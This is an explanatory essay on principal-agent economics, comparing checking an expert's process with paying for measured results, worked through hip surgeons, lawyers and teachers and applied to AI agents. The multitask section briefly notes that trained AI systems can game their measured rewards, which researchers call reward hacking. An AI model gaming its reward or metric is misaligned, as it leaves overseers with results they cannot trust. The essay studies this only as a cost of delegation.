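# Checking an Expert's Work or Paying for Results: Principal-Agent Economics and Superhuman AI

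## What it means to check an expert's work or to pay for results

In a principal-agent relationship, one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, and bears the result. The principal may be a patient, a client or a company's shareholders, and the agent may be a person, a firm or an AI system. The principal can control the work through process checking, which means inspecting the agent's actions, methods or reasoning. Economists call this input monitoring. Another way is to pay for outcomes, or use output-based pay, which makes the agent's reward depend on a measure of the result. Economists have formally modeled this choice since the 1970s, mostly with human workers in mind. People now face the same choice when they delegate to AI systems more capable than themselves.

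When a patient needs a new hip, the patient is the principal and the surgeon is the agent. The process is what the surgeon does: studying the scans, choosing an implant, keeping the wound sterile, and setting the joint at the right angle. The outcome is a hip that carries weight without pain for years. A hospital could have a second surgeon watch the operation, or it could pay the first one more when patients walk well. Process and outcome are the ends of a scale, and a principal can pick a measure anywhere on it. Much of what a hospital can record lies in between. An X-ray an hour after surgery shows the angle of the implant, which is partly evidence of the surgeon's work and partly an early result. The infection rate a month later is closer to an outcome, since it depends on the patient's health as well as the surgeon's care.

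VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* also uses the example of surgeons, whose job meets neither of two conditions that would make pay easy to set. The first is that everyone can see the effort and knows the best way to do the job. A plain wage is then enough, and the employer can stop paying when the effort stops. The second is that results depend only on effort, not luck. Seeing the result is then as good as seeing the effort, and a bonus works.

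### What delegation costs

Moral hazard arises when the agent's actions are hidden and its interests differ from the principal's. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) that the agent may then raise its own payoff while reducing the two parties' combined gain. For example, a surgeon might fit an extra operation into the day by hurrying all of them. This requires no fraud, only that being careful takes time or effort and that the patient cannot see how careful the surgeon was.

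Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, divided the cost of delegating to an agent into three parts, which together they call agency costs. The first is the principal's spending on monitoring, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as checks on the agent's process. The second is the agent's spending on bonding, meaning guarantees, such as a builder's warranty, that it will not harm the principal or will compensate the principal if it does. The third is the residual loss, the dollar value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from the ones that would serve the principal best. The principal does best by minimizing the total, which can mean accepting some bad decisions when preventing them would cost more than they do.

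Selling the task to an agent who is indifferent to risk should remove the problem, provided the agent has enough money to pay for the task and absorb the losses from a disaster. The agent pays a fixed fee and keeps the entire result, good or bad, so it has every reason to choose well. Limited liability caps how much the agent can lose. Sappington's *Limited Liability Contracts* studied what the principal should do when a risk-indifferent agent has this protection.

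The cap makes careful work more expensive for the client. Suppose such work costs a contractor $10,000 in extra time and raises the chance of success from 60 to 80 percent. The client sees only success or failure and cannot take money back after a failure, and the contractor has no better offer elsewhere. To make care worthwhile, the client must promise a success bonus of $50,000, so that the 20-point increase in the chance of earning it is worth $10,000. A careful contractor then collects $40,000 on average, while a client who could watch the work would pay only $10,000. The $30,000 difference is an agency rent, which is what the agent earns above the least it would accept because the principal cannot see or judge its actions.

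### A model with one task

The standard model leaves limited liability aside and concentrates on luck. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, derives it in a few lines. The agent chooses a level of effort e, and the principal sees only the output x:

x = e + ε

Here ε is noise, meaning everything other than the agent's actions that affects the result, with mean zero and variance σ². Effort is any action that helps the principal but burdens the agent. The agent's pay is s + b·x, where s is a fixed sum and b is the agent's share of the output x. If b is zero, the agent earns a salary, and if b is one, the agent receives the full value of every extra unit of output.

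The agent dislikes effort, at a cost C(e) that climbs more steeply the harder it works, and it dislikes risk. The principal, who typically has other projects to average over, cares only about expected profit. Because pay includes b·ε, its variance is b²σ². If the noise follows a normal distribution and the agent's dislike of risk does not change with its wealth, the contract is worth this much to the agent:

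s + b·e − C(e) − ½·r·b²·σ²

The last term is the price of bearing risk, and r measures how strongly the agent dislikes it. The agent keeps adding effort until the next unit costs exactly what it earns, which means C′(e) = b, where C′ is the marginal cost of effort. The principal expects to keep (1 − b)·e − s. Adding the two sides together, the payments cancel:

joint gain = e − C(e) − ½·r·b²·σ²

The fixed sum s only divides this gain between the parties, so both want the b that makes it largest. Raising b slightly brings forth extra effort at the rate 1/C″, where C″ is the speed at which marginal cost rises. Each extra unit of effort adds one unit of output and costs C′(e), which equals b, for a net gain of 1 − b. Against that, the extra risk costs r·b·σ². At the best share the two balance, (1 − b)/C″ = r·b·σ², and rearranging gives

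b = 1/(1 + r·C″·σ²)

The share always lies between zero and one. It falls when the agent is more afraid of risk (higher r), when luck affects the results more (higher σ²), or when the agent responds less to extra pay (higher C″).

As a numerical example, let C(e) = ½e², so that C″ = 1, and let r = 1. The table compares a measure of output with little noise, a noisier one, and the case in which the principal can see effort directly.

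| What the principal can see | Noise σ² | Best share b | Effort e | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, little noise | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Output, much noise | 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Effort itself | any | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

When results are very noisy, paying for them barely works. A large share would expose the agent to risk that the principal must compensate it for, so the best contract is close to a salary, and effort drops to a fifth of what it should be.

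A straight-line share needs justifying, because the economist James Mirrlees showed that in this same model a flat wage combined with a ruinous penalty for extremely bad results comes arbitrarily close to the bottom row of the table. Holmström (2016) calls the example extremely unrealistic in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, and any cap on the agent's losses rules out the penalty. Agents can also game thresholds. For example, a salesperson who has already hit the month's target may hold the next sale back until the following month, whereas a constant share rewards each sale equally whenever it comes. Holmström and Paul Milgrom proved in 1987 that a linear contract can be the best one available for an agent who acts repeatedly and watches results accumulate.

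The formula predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. *The Provision of Incentives in Firms* (Prendergast, 1999) reviews the research and finds plenty of evidence that people respond to performance pay, but less that employers design contracts the way the theory predicts.

### Which information belongs in the contract

Output need not be the only thing the principal looks at. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Holmström asked when a further signal y, observed alongside output x, would let the two parties write a better contract. His answer, now known as the informativeness principle, is that y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what x already carries. Formally, y is worthless when the joint probability of the two signals splits as

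f(x, y | e) = g(x | e) · h(y | x)

because effort e then appears only in the part that concerns x. Once the principal knows x, learning y changes nothing about what the agent probably did.

Theft insurance illustrates both parts of the result. A good lock makes a burglary less likely, but suppose it doesn't affect how much a burglar takes. A break-in is then evidence about the householder's precautions, and the size of the loss adds nothing to that evidence. The best policy therefore has a fixed deductible for any break-in and covers the rest of the loss, however large.

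A signal that doesn't reflect effort can still be useful if it helps explain luck. In Holmström's 1979 paper, a repairman's machine may fail because of a part outside his control. If the owner can find out that this part broke, the repairman should be paid more than for other failures. For surgeons, the equivalent signals are the patient's age and other illnesses. *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (Stole, 1993) shows that in the linear model, a signal whose correlation with the noise is ρ cuts the effective variance from σ² to σ²(1 − ρ²). In the noisy case above, a signal that accounts for three quarters of the variance (ρ² = 0.75) cuts it from 4 to 1, which raises the best share from 0.2 to 0.5 and the joint gain from 0.10 to 0.25.

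Process checks are signals too. Holmström concluded that even casual supervision can benefit both parties, however noisy the supervisor's impression, so long as it costs nothing to obtain and use. That condition matters because the theorem does not establish how much a given signal is worth. The theorem does suggest that a principal can economise by investigating only after a bad result, or at random. If an inspection reveals the action exactly and the penalty can be as heavy as the principal likes, very rare inspections are enough. Limited liability caps the penalty, so the principal must inspect more often.

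The principle also assumes that a job involves only one kind of effort. If a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them, paying for those parts draws effort away from the others. Economists call this the multitask problem.

### Why the model favours watching

In the bottom row of the table, the principal sees effort and can offer a fixed fee for the right amount of it and nothing for less. The agent bears no risk and works at the efficient level, and the joint gain reaches its maximum of 0.50, which economists call the first-best. Watching is therefore worth up to 0.10 when output is a clean measure of effort and up to 0.40 when it is a noisy one. The principal should watch if it costs less than that, so a worse measure of results justifies spending more on seeing the work.

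A related model, in which the agent has private information but luck doesn't affect output, leads to a partly similar conclusion. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, reports that when measures of input and output are equally informative, monitoring input is better exactly when the principal keeps what is left after everyone else is paid.

The fixed-fee contract requires more than seeing the agent's effort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences points out that a visible action may still be hard to describe in advance or impossible for a court to verify. The principal must also know which effort to ask for. This is trivial in the one-task model, because each unit of effort adds one unit of output and the principal knows the agent's cost function, so the right level is where C′(e) = 1. Some parts of surgery are like that. A nurse with a checklist can tell whether the surgeon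 scrubbed in properly. But when the surgeon finds brittle bone halfway through and switches to a different implant, the nurse can record exactly when the switch happened without knowing whether it was right. The surgeon is acting on specific knowledge, meaning knowledge of the best action that the surgeon cannot easily pass on. The one-task model does not account for such knowledge.

### Process and outcome for an AI agent

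An AI agent is a system, today usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. Its process is the record of those steps, including the files it opened, the commands it ran, the sources it consulted, and the reasoning it wrote out. Its outcome is what it produces at the end, such as a program that passes its tests, a proof that a checking program accepts, or a profit in a trading account. The agent earns no ordinary wage, and the nearest equivalents are the reward a developer gives it in training and the fee a customer pays the developer.

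Some of these outcomes are much noisier than others. A month's trading profit may be mostly luck, while a proof checker returns the same result every time for the same proof. Whether something counts as process or outcome also depends on what the principal asked for. For example, a mathematician who wants a theorem settled can treat the finished proof as the outcome and ignore the thousands of failed attempts behind it, even though the checker goes through that proof line by line.

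## Why an agent's expertise favours paying for results

A principal who hires an expert usually doesn't know exactly what to ask for, and often hires the expert for that reason. Seeing everything the expert does is then worth less than in the one-task model, and paying for results becomes more attractive, even when results are noisy.

### Knowledge that is costly to pass on

*Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) distinguishes specific knowledge, which is hard to pass to another person, from general knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, which is easy to pass on. Knowledge counts as transferred only if the recipient understands it well enough to act on it, so someone who buys a physics textbook has not yet acquired the knowledge in it.

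Some specific knowledge is scientific and takes years to absorb. Some is local, like the quirks of a particular machine. Before a decision, nobody knows which local facts will matter, so the expert would have to pass on a much larger body of knowledge, most of which the principal would never use. The effort of sharing local knowledge should be judged by that whole body, even though the few facts that mattered can look easy to pass on afterwards.

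An organisation can pass knowledge to whoever makes a decision, or let the person who already has the knowledge decide. Jensen and Meckling compare the two by considering what happens as a company moves a decision down its hierarchy, away from the chief executive. Losses from poor information fall as the decision gets closer to the people who know most about it, but agency costs rise because those people have their own aims. The best level for the decision is the one where moving it another step down would add as much in agency costs as it saved in losses from poor information. Even at that level, the company makes some bad decisions because the decision-maker lacks knowledge and others because interests conflict.

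New technology that makes knowledge easier to move can shift that point either way. Mrs. Fields' Cookies centralized its decisions by using computers to collect detailed, timely information from its shops, which let headquarters direct them almost hour by hour. The retailer J.C. Penney decentralized its decisions by using satellite television to show its goods to store managers, who could then choose stock to suit local tastes.

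Controlling an expert by rules also has a weakness, because someone who writes a rule without local knowledge will forbid some good actions along with the bad ones. A hospital that required the same implant for every hip would prevent some careless choices, but it would also prevent a surgeon who found brittle bone from switching implants. Jensen and Meckling conclude that rules work well when the rule-maker has the relevant knowledge, or when the forbidden act is almost never right, as with theft.

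A principal who measures results needs to know less about the agent's work. A division run as a cost centre must supply a set quantity as cheaply as possible, so head office has to choose the right quantity and check that quality hasn't slipped. If the division is run as a profit centre, head office looks at revenue minus cost. If customers can buy elsewhere, their purchases already reflect their judgement of quality and timeliness, so head office has less need to judge these itself.

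### Hiring someone to decide

Many experts decide what to do as well as carrying it out. In standard principal-agent models, the agent only makes an agreed project more likely to succeed. *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation* points instead to chief executives and pension-fund managers, whose job is largely to make well-informed investment decisions. *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (2025) treats hiring an expert to acquire information as fundamentally different from hiring an agent to produce output.

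*Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987) divides such a job into planning, when the expert gathers information, and implementation, when the expert chooses what to do. Its main point is that because the principal cannot verify the planning, there is moral hazard in the implementation too, even if carrying out a decision costs the expert nothing. The principal ties pay to the result of the decision, which is evidence about the planning, and this gives the expert a reason to choose whatever pays them best.

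Suppose an adviser must pick one of two investments for a client. The safe one earns $100,000 for certain, and the risky one earns either $200,000 or nothing, with even odds as far as anyone knows. With $3,000 worth of research work, the adviser could learn whether the risky investment's true chance of success is 80 percent or 20 percent, which are equally likely. Doing this research and acting on it raises the client's expected profit from $100,000 to $130,000.

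If paid a flat fee, the adviser can skip the research, choose the safe investment and look prudent. A bonus paid only when the risky investment succeeds would lead the adviser to choose that investment whatever the research showed. A 10 percent share of the profit solves both problems. It pays $10,000 for the safe investment and $20,000 for a risky success, so an adviser who does no research expects $10,000 from either choice. An adviser who does the research and follows it expects $13,000, and the extra $3,000 just covers the work.

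The client keeps $117,000 on average under this contract. If the client could verify the research, it would pay $3,000 for it and keep $127,000. The $10,000 difference is an agency rent. The client could not easily recover it by watching the adviser, because it can count the hours the adviser spends with the documents but cannot see how much thought the adviser puts into the work.

### Assigning the project or delegating the choice

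*The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) gives the example of a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada but has little experience of Armenia. It makes most of the Canadian decisions itself, monitors mainly what the manager there does, and pays a salary with a small bonus. It leaves the Armenian decisions largely to the manager there and ties that manager's pay to the project's profit. The one-task model implies instead that the Canadian manager should have the stronger performance pay, because the company can measure performance more precisely in Canada.

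Prendergast's model explains why. The agent can work on one of n projects, and project i produces

y = pᵢ + e

where e is effort and pᵢ is how profitable the project is before any effort goes into it. The agent knows every pᵢ. The principal knows only how the possible values are distributed, with variance σ². In the one-task model σ² measured luck, which the agent could do nothing about. Here it measures the principal's uncertainty about which project is best, and the agent can resolve that uncertainty. Everyone is indifferent to risk, so the usual argument against performance pay plays no part.

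The principal can observe effort at a cost m_e or output at a higher cost m_y, which represents everything that makes performance pay expensive, including any distortions it causes.

If the agent did not care which project it worked on, the principal could monitor its effort, reimburse the cost of that effort and let the agent choose the project. The agent would have no reason to avoid the most profitable one, so this cheaper kind of monitoring would be enough. Prendergast therefore assumes that one of the projects gives the agent a small private benefit B, and that the principal doesn't know which one. If the agent is free to choose and earns the same for effort on any project, it will always choose the one that gives it B.

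With two projects whose profitability follows the same normal distribution with mean zero, the joint gain is

watching effort: e* − C(e*) + B − m_e

paying on output: σ/√π + e* − C(e*) + B/2 − m_y

where e* is the efficient level of effort. When the principal watches effort, it has no reason to forbid the agent's favourite, since both projects look the same to it, and the agent enjoys B. When the principal pays on output, the agent receives the full value of any extra output and picks the more profitable project, which is its favourite only half the time.

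The term σ/√π is what the better choice adds. The better of two projects equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is zero in expectation, and the expected gap between two independent normal draws is 2σ/√π. Paying on output is therefore better when

σ/√π > m_y − m_e + B/2

Suppose performance pay costs the company $300,000 more than watching effort, and working on the favourite is worth $40,000 to the manager, so the right-hand side is $320,000. If σ is $200,000 in Canada, choosing the better project adds only about $113,000, and the company should assign a project and watch the manager's effort. If σ is $2 million in Armenia, choosing the better project adds about $1.13 million, and the company should delegate. The two methods break even when σ is about $567,000.

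The more the principal already knows, the less delegating is worth. Prendergast also considers two projects whose profits are spread evenly over ranges of equal width, with one expected to earn more than the other. Suppose each range extends $1 million on either side of the expected value. If the projects have the same expected value, letting the agent choose adds an average of $333,000 to profit. The gain falls to $141,000 if one project is expected to earn $500,000 more, and to $42,000 if it is expected to earn $1 million more. At a difference of $2 million, the agent's knowledge adds nothing, because the project that looks better cannot turn out worse. With the monitoring costs above, the company should delegate in only the first of these cases, when the projects look equally good.

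More complex jobs favour paying for results. Adding a third project to the normal example lowers the break-even σ from $567,000 to about $386,000, because the best of three projects is likely to beat one picked blindly by a wider margin than the best of two would. At moderate levels of uncertainty, the principal may also delegate in part, ruling out the least promising projects and letting the agent choose among the rest while still paying for effort. Hospitals do something similar when they approve a list of implants and let the surgeon choose from it.

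A principal can recover some of the value of an expert's knowledge by asking which project is best. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* compares taking an expert's advice with handing over the decision. An expert with the authority to decide learns which action suits it best and takes that action, while a decision maker who only takes advice discounts advice based on that kind of information. In Prendergast's model, an agent choosing among three projects can usefully rule out one that neither side wants. The principal then picks at random between the remaining two, because it cannot tell which is the agent's favourite and which is the most profitable. Being able to ask the agent raises the level of uncertainty at which performance pay becomes worthwhile, but above that level the principal still does better by paying for output.

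Shared tastes have a similar effect. If the agent tends to enjoy the most profitable project, the principal can let it choose without paying on output. A correlation of ρ between their preferences multiplies the break-even σ in the two-project example by 1/(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 doubles it to about $1.13 million.

The argument can hold even if the agent knows no more than the principal at the start. In a new company, perhaps nobody knows what an employee should be doing in three months. A contract that paid for actions would have to be rewritten whenever the best action changed, while one that paid for profit could stay the same. Prendergast proposed the model to explain why performance pay is often more common in riskier settings, as it is in franchising and sharecropping.

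### What the agent's knowledge is worth

The company in Prendergast's model mostly chooses between watching effort and measuring output. *Specific Knowledge and Performance Measurement* (Raith, 2008) studies contracts that can use both. A one-task version of the model shows how much an agent's knowledge is worth.

Suppose a lawyer is pursuing a claim for a client. The lawyer chooses effort a, at a cost of a²/2, and wins with probability aθ. The strength of the claim, θ, is either 1 + t or 1 − t, with equal probability. After reading the file, the lawyer judges which it is, and is right with probability (1 + k)/2. That judgement is no better than a coin toss if k is zero, and always right if k is one. So t measures how much there is to know about the claim, and k measures how much of it the lawyer knows. Winning is worth v, which must be at most 1/4 to keep the probability of winning from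 exceeding one.

Without the lawyer's opinion, the expected strength of the claim is 1. The surplus is v·a − a²/2, which is largest when a = v, and it comes to v²/2. After a favourable reading, the expected strength is

(1 + k)/2 · (1 + t) + (1 − k)/2 · (1 − t) = 1 + kt

The best effort is then v(1 + kt), and the surplus is v²(1 + kt)²/2. After an unfavourable reading, kt enters with a minus sign. The two readings are equally likely, so the average surplus is

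v²(1 + k²t²)/2

and the lawyer's knowledge adds v²k²t²/2.

In this example, one unit of value is $1 million, v = 0.2, t = 0.8 and k = 0.75. The claim is worth $200,000 if it succeeds, and the lawyer's reading of the file is right seven times in eight.

| | Effort a | Chance of winning | Expected recovery | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge unused | 0.20 | 20.0% | $40,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
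| Claim looks strong | 0.32 | 51.2% | $102,400 | $51,200 | $51,200 |
| Claim looks weak | 0.08 | 3.2% | $6,400 | $3,200 | $3,200 |
| Average, knowledge used | 0.20 | 27.2% | $54,400 | $27,200 | $27,200 |

Using the knowledge raises the surplus by $7,200, or 36 percent, with no increase in average effort. The lawyer works harder on strong claims and less on weak ones. The gain is proportional to the square of k, so halving k to 0.375 cuts the gain to $1,800.

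Suppose the client can measure effort perfectly and pays a fixed fee for an effort of 0.20. The lawyer will deliver that effort on every claim, strong or weak. The verdict still carries information about whether that much effort suited the claim. The informativeness principle, if applied to effort alone, would imply leaving the verdict out of the contract, because a win or a loss adds nothing to what the client already knows about effort. Raith found that pay based on effort exposes the agent to the least risk, that only pay based on output encourages the agent to use its knowledge efficiently, and that the best contract generally uses both.

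The client must weigh the $7,200 gain from paying for results against its cost. If the lawyer has enough money, the client can sell the claim for up to $27,200, and the lawyer will then choose the right amount of effort. But the lawyer also takes on a gamble that pays $200,000 about a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If the lawyer wants more than $7,200 for bearing that risk, the client should buy a fixed amount of effort instead.

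Paying for results has a different cost when the lawyer cannot pay up front. Suppose the client pays only a share of the winnings. The client keeps the most money by offering half, because a smaller share weakens the lawyer's effort and a larger one gives too much away. The client then keeps $13,600, less than the $20,000 it would keep by buying fixed effort. Even if the claim's strength varied as much as possible (t = 1) and the lawyer read it perfectly (k = 1), the client would only match the $20,000. So in this example, a pure success fee never beats a fixed fee when the client can see effort perfectly and the lawyer has no money to put in, however expert the lawyer is.

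Combining the two measures does better. If the client reimburses 90 percent of the cost of effort and gives the lawyer 10 percent of the winnings, the lawyer bears one tenth of the cost and receives one tenth of the benefit, so the effort that is best for the lawyer is also best for the pair. The lawyer earns an average rent of $2,720 and the client keeps $24,480, which is $4,480 more than with fixed effort. The verdict now changes the lawyer's pay by $20,000 instead of $200,000. In this example, measuring effort makes outcome pay cheaper to use, but the client still needs it.

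A small share gives the lawyer only a weak reason to use what it knows, even though in theory the client could cut that share almost to zero and keep nearly everything. Putting an average effort of 0.20 into a strong claim wastes $7,200. The lawyer bears $720 of that loss with a 10 percent share but only $72 with a 1 percent share, which even a mild preference for finishing early could outweigh.

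Mistakes about the agent's costs also do more damage when the agent's share of the outcome is small. If the client overestimates the cost of effort by 3 percent and reimburses 90 percent of that estimate, the lawyer works 37 percent too hard. If the client and lawyer split costs and winnings evenly, the same mistake raises effort by only 3 percent. A principal who knows little about the expert's costs and preferences therefore has to offer a larger share of the outcome and pay the higher risk cost or rent that comes with it.

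### Who keeps the residual

An agent's greater knowledge doesn't always favour paying for results. Monitoring input suits a principal who keeps the residual, which is what is left after everyone else is paid. Khalil and Lawarree (1995), in *Input Versus Output Monitoring*, found that monitoring output is more efficient when the agent keeps the residual, and that a principal who can choose both what to monitor and who keeps the residual should monitor input and keep the residual.

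For example, suppose a fast builder needs 50 hours to put up a wall and a slow one needs 80. An hour's work costs either builder $50, and the client cannot tell which kind it has hired. If the client pays by the wall, it must offer $4,000 for a slow builder to accept, so a fast builder makes $1,500 more than the work costs. If the client counts hours and pays $50 for each, a fast builder receives $2,500 and the client saves the $1,500.

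Now suppose the builder owns the finished walls, sells them and pays the client a charge, much as a franchisee does. Counting hours no longer gives the client the benefit of a fast builder's speed, because the builder produces more walls in the same time and keeps the proceeds. The client does better to base the charge on the number of walls.

The hourly contract works because the fast builder gains nothing by stretching the job to 80 hours. But the builder also loses nothing by doing so, and any small reason to linger would lead it to waste the client's money. Prendergast's agent has such a reason because it has a favourite project. The principal can watch the work and avoid paying a rent if the agent will use its knowledge well without a reward, but may need to pay for results to benefit from that knowledge if the agent has even slight preferences of its own.

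### What the argument assumes

These models assume that the agent's knowledge is as good as the agent believes. Outcome pay cannot correct an expert who is sincerely wrong, because a share of the winnings encourages the expert to act on its beliefs whether or not they are true. Suppose the lawyer completely trusts its reading of the file, but that reading is no better than a coin toss. The lawyer will put great effort into half the claims and very little into the other half. With v = 0.2 and t = 0.8, the surplus falls to $7,200, well below the $20,000 available from ignoring the lawyer's opinion and buying a fixed amount of effort.

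The principal also needs some idea of how much there is to know, so that it can judge whether the agent's knowledge is worth more than the cost of outcome pay. It doesn't have to know which project is best or whether a particular claim is strong. In Prendergast's model the judgement depends on σ, and in the lawyer's case on t and k. A principal who is new to a field may find these parameters hard to estimate. The results must also arrive while the parties can still settle payment, which is easier for a lawsuit than for a hip implant meant to last 20 years.

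Above all, the principal needs a good measure of output. Prendergast shows that if the measure is equally unreliable everywhere, the principal should still switch to outcome pay, but only at a higher level of uncertainty. But the measure may get worse as uncertainty grows, for instance if the manager in Armenia can doctor the accounts more easily than the one in Canada. If it gets worse fast enough, the conclusion reverses. The principal should then pay for results in Canada and monitor effort in Armenia, even though it knows less about what the manager in Armenia should be doing.

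## When measured results mislead the principal

The doctored accounts in Armenia are an example of a common problem. A principal who pays for results is in practice paying for a number, and the agent has a reason to raise that number in whatever way is easiest. When the number covers only part of the job, this is called the multitask problem. In some fields, an agent with no skill can produce excellent numbers for years before the losses appear.

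### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching creative thinking and written and spoken expression in favour of the narrow skills on the test, and argued for a fixed salary instead. In an extreme case in 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, cheated by giving her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. AI researchers call similar behaviour in trained systems reward hacking.

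The model adds a second task to the one-task model. A teacher puts effort e₁ into basic skills and e₂ into higher-order thinking, and the test measures only basic skills:

x = e₁ + ε

The teacher's pay is again s + b·x. One more unit of effort on the first task is worth B₁ to the school and costs the teacher C₁. For the second task, these values are B₂ and C₂. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which C₁ and C₂ rise as the teacher does more of the corresponding task. C₁₂ is how much an extra unit of one task raises the marginal cost of the other. It is positive when the tasks compete for the same hours or energy, and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

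Effort is counted from the level the teacher would supply on a flat salary, so a negative number means less effort than that. How much an agent would work without a bonus has no effect on the best contract in the one-task model, but it matters a great deal when there are two tasks. The school then gets unmeasured work only from this unrewarded effort, and a bonus for other work can reduce it.

The teacher adds effort on basic skills until C₁ = b. Higher-order thinking earns nothing extra, so the teacher stops where C₂ = 0. Now suppose the school raises b enough to bring forth one more unit of e₁. That unit pushes up the marginal cost of e₂ by C₁₂, and the teacher brings it back to zero by cutting e₂ by C₁₂/C₂₂. The school gains B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂, and the change costs the teacher b. Cutting e₂ also makes room for e₁, which therefore responds to a higher share at the rate 1/(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).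 The extra risk costs r·b·σ², as before. At the best share the net gain and the cost of risk balance:

(B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − b) / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂) = r·b·σ²

Rearranging gives

b = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·σ²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

As an example, let B₁ = B₂ = 1, C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and r·σ² = 1. The table compares each contract with a flat salary.

| Link between tasks C₁₂ | Best share b | Change in e₁ | Change in e₂ | Joint gain at best share | Joint gain if b = 0.5 |
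|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.86 | +1.14 | +0.57 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | +0.44 | −0.40 | 0.02 | −0.52 |

When the tasks don't interact, the best share is 0.5, as in the one-task model. It drops to about 0.29 when C₁₂ is 0.5 and goes to zero as C₁₂ nears 1. In the bottom row, the bonus adds 0.44 units of basic-skills teaching and reduces the other kind by 0.40 units, so most of the added effort comes from the other teaching. A school that overlooked the second task and kept the share at 0.5 would do much worse than with a flat salary, provided the teacher had that much unrewarded effort to withdraw.

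A more accurate test of basic skills would not solve the problem. With no noise, the formula in this example becomes b = 1 − C₁₂, so when C₁₂ is 0.5 the best share is still only 0.5, compared with 1 in the one-task model. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the best share is negative. With B₂ = 3 and C₁₂ = 0.5 it is −0.29, so the school would like to penalise good scores to free time for thinking. But teachers can always lower scores without effort, and once the school allows for that, a flat salary may be its best option.

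Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. The owner can measure speed but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. On a fixed wage, a contractor who enjoys working up to a certain number of hours will work those hours and divide them however the owner asks. With even a small bonus for speed, the contractor gains more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on anything else, and so spends every hour on speed. If a job done without care is worth nothing to the owner, the best contract includes no bonus, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

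Commercial construction contracts often do contain such clauses. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to standardization, which lets commercial buyers specify and monitor quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would nullify any deadline.

If the first explanation is right, process checking can make outcome pay more useful. In the one-task model, a principal who could see effort had no need to pay for output. But a builder's client can safely offer a bonus for speed only if the client inspects the wiring. Piece rates in manufacturing fit this pattern. They are relatively rare, and the factories that use them often also monitor quality carefully.

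### Restrictions in place of incentives

A principal can also encourage a task by taking away the alternatives. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that it is easier to ban an activity than to limit it. For example, an office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a limit of 2 percent of working hours.

Suppose a salesperson's time is worth $100 an hour to the employer, and the salesperson keeps a share b of that as commission. The salesperson also has a side business, which brings in 200√t dollars from t hours a month. Each extra hour on the side earns less than the one before, so the salesperson stops when another would earn only as much as an hour of selling. This happens when 100/√t = 100b, or t = 1/b². In the model, all of that time comes out of the employer's work.

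With a share of 0.8, the side business takes about 1.6 hours a month. It earns the salesperson $250 and costs the employer's business $156, so the employer should allow it and can split the gain with the salesperson through the fixed part of the salary. With a share of 0.25, the side business takes 16 hours, earns the salesperson $800 and costs the employer's business $1,600, so the employer should ban it. The break-even share is 0.5.

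When performance is harder to measure, the best share is lower, so more activities are worth banning. A bureaucrat on a fixed wage should therefore face more restrictions than a salesperson on commission. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as an optimal response to the difficulty of measuring and rewarding performance.

Jensen and Meckling's case for rules depended on the rule-maker's knowledge, or on forbidding acts that are almost never right. The argument here can justify banning a useful activity because the agent would spend too many hours on it, even if it would be more valuable than a permitted activity for any given number of hours. The employer needs to know what tempts the agent, but not how to do the agent's job.

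Some evidence from the electronics industry fits the theory. Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein studied whether firms sold components through their own employees or through independent representatives. The best predictor was how hard it was to measure an individual's sales, and firms were more likely to use employees when this was hard. One reason could be that an employer can stop its staff from selling other companies' products. Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a second explanation that fits equally well. An independent representative owns the customers' goodwill, but the firm owns it when an employee does the selling. A firm that cannot measure goodwill may therefore prefer to use employees and pay them a flat wage.

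Where tasks can be separated, the principal can give them to different people. One teacher could teach basic skills and be paid based on test scores, while another teaches higher-order thinking for a salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that, with two identical workers, it can be best to put all the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the rest in another with weaker ones. Separating tasks isn't possible when speed and quality are aspects of the same work, as they are in a surgical operation.

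### Measures the agent can exploit

A measure can mislead even when the job has one task and the measure is right on average. The economist George Baker studied such measures in 1992, and Prendergast adapts the idea to the choice between projects. True output is still p + e, the project's profitability plus effort, but the principal sees

p + μe

The multiplier μ averages one, and only the agent knows its value. Suppose a division's accounts record a manager's work at 1.5 times its value in some months and at 0.5 times its value in others, with equal odds. Effort e produces value e and costs the manager e²/2, so the efficient effort is always 1, which yields a surplus of 0.5. A manager who receives a share b of the recorded value instead chooses e = bμ. With a full share (b = 1), effort is 1.5 in the months when the accounts overstate the work and 0.5 in the others, and the surplus is only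 0.375 in each.

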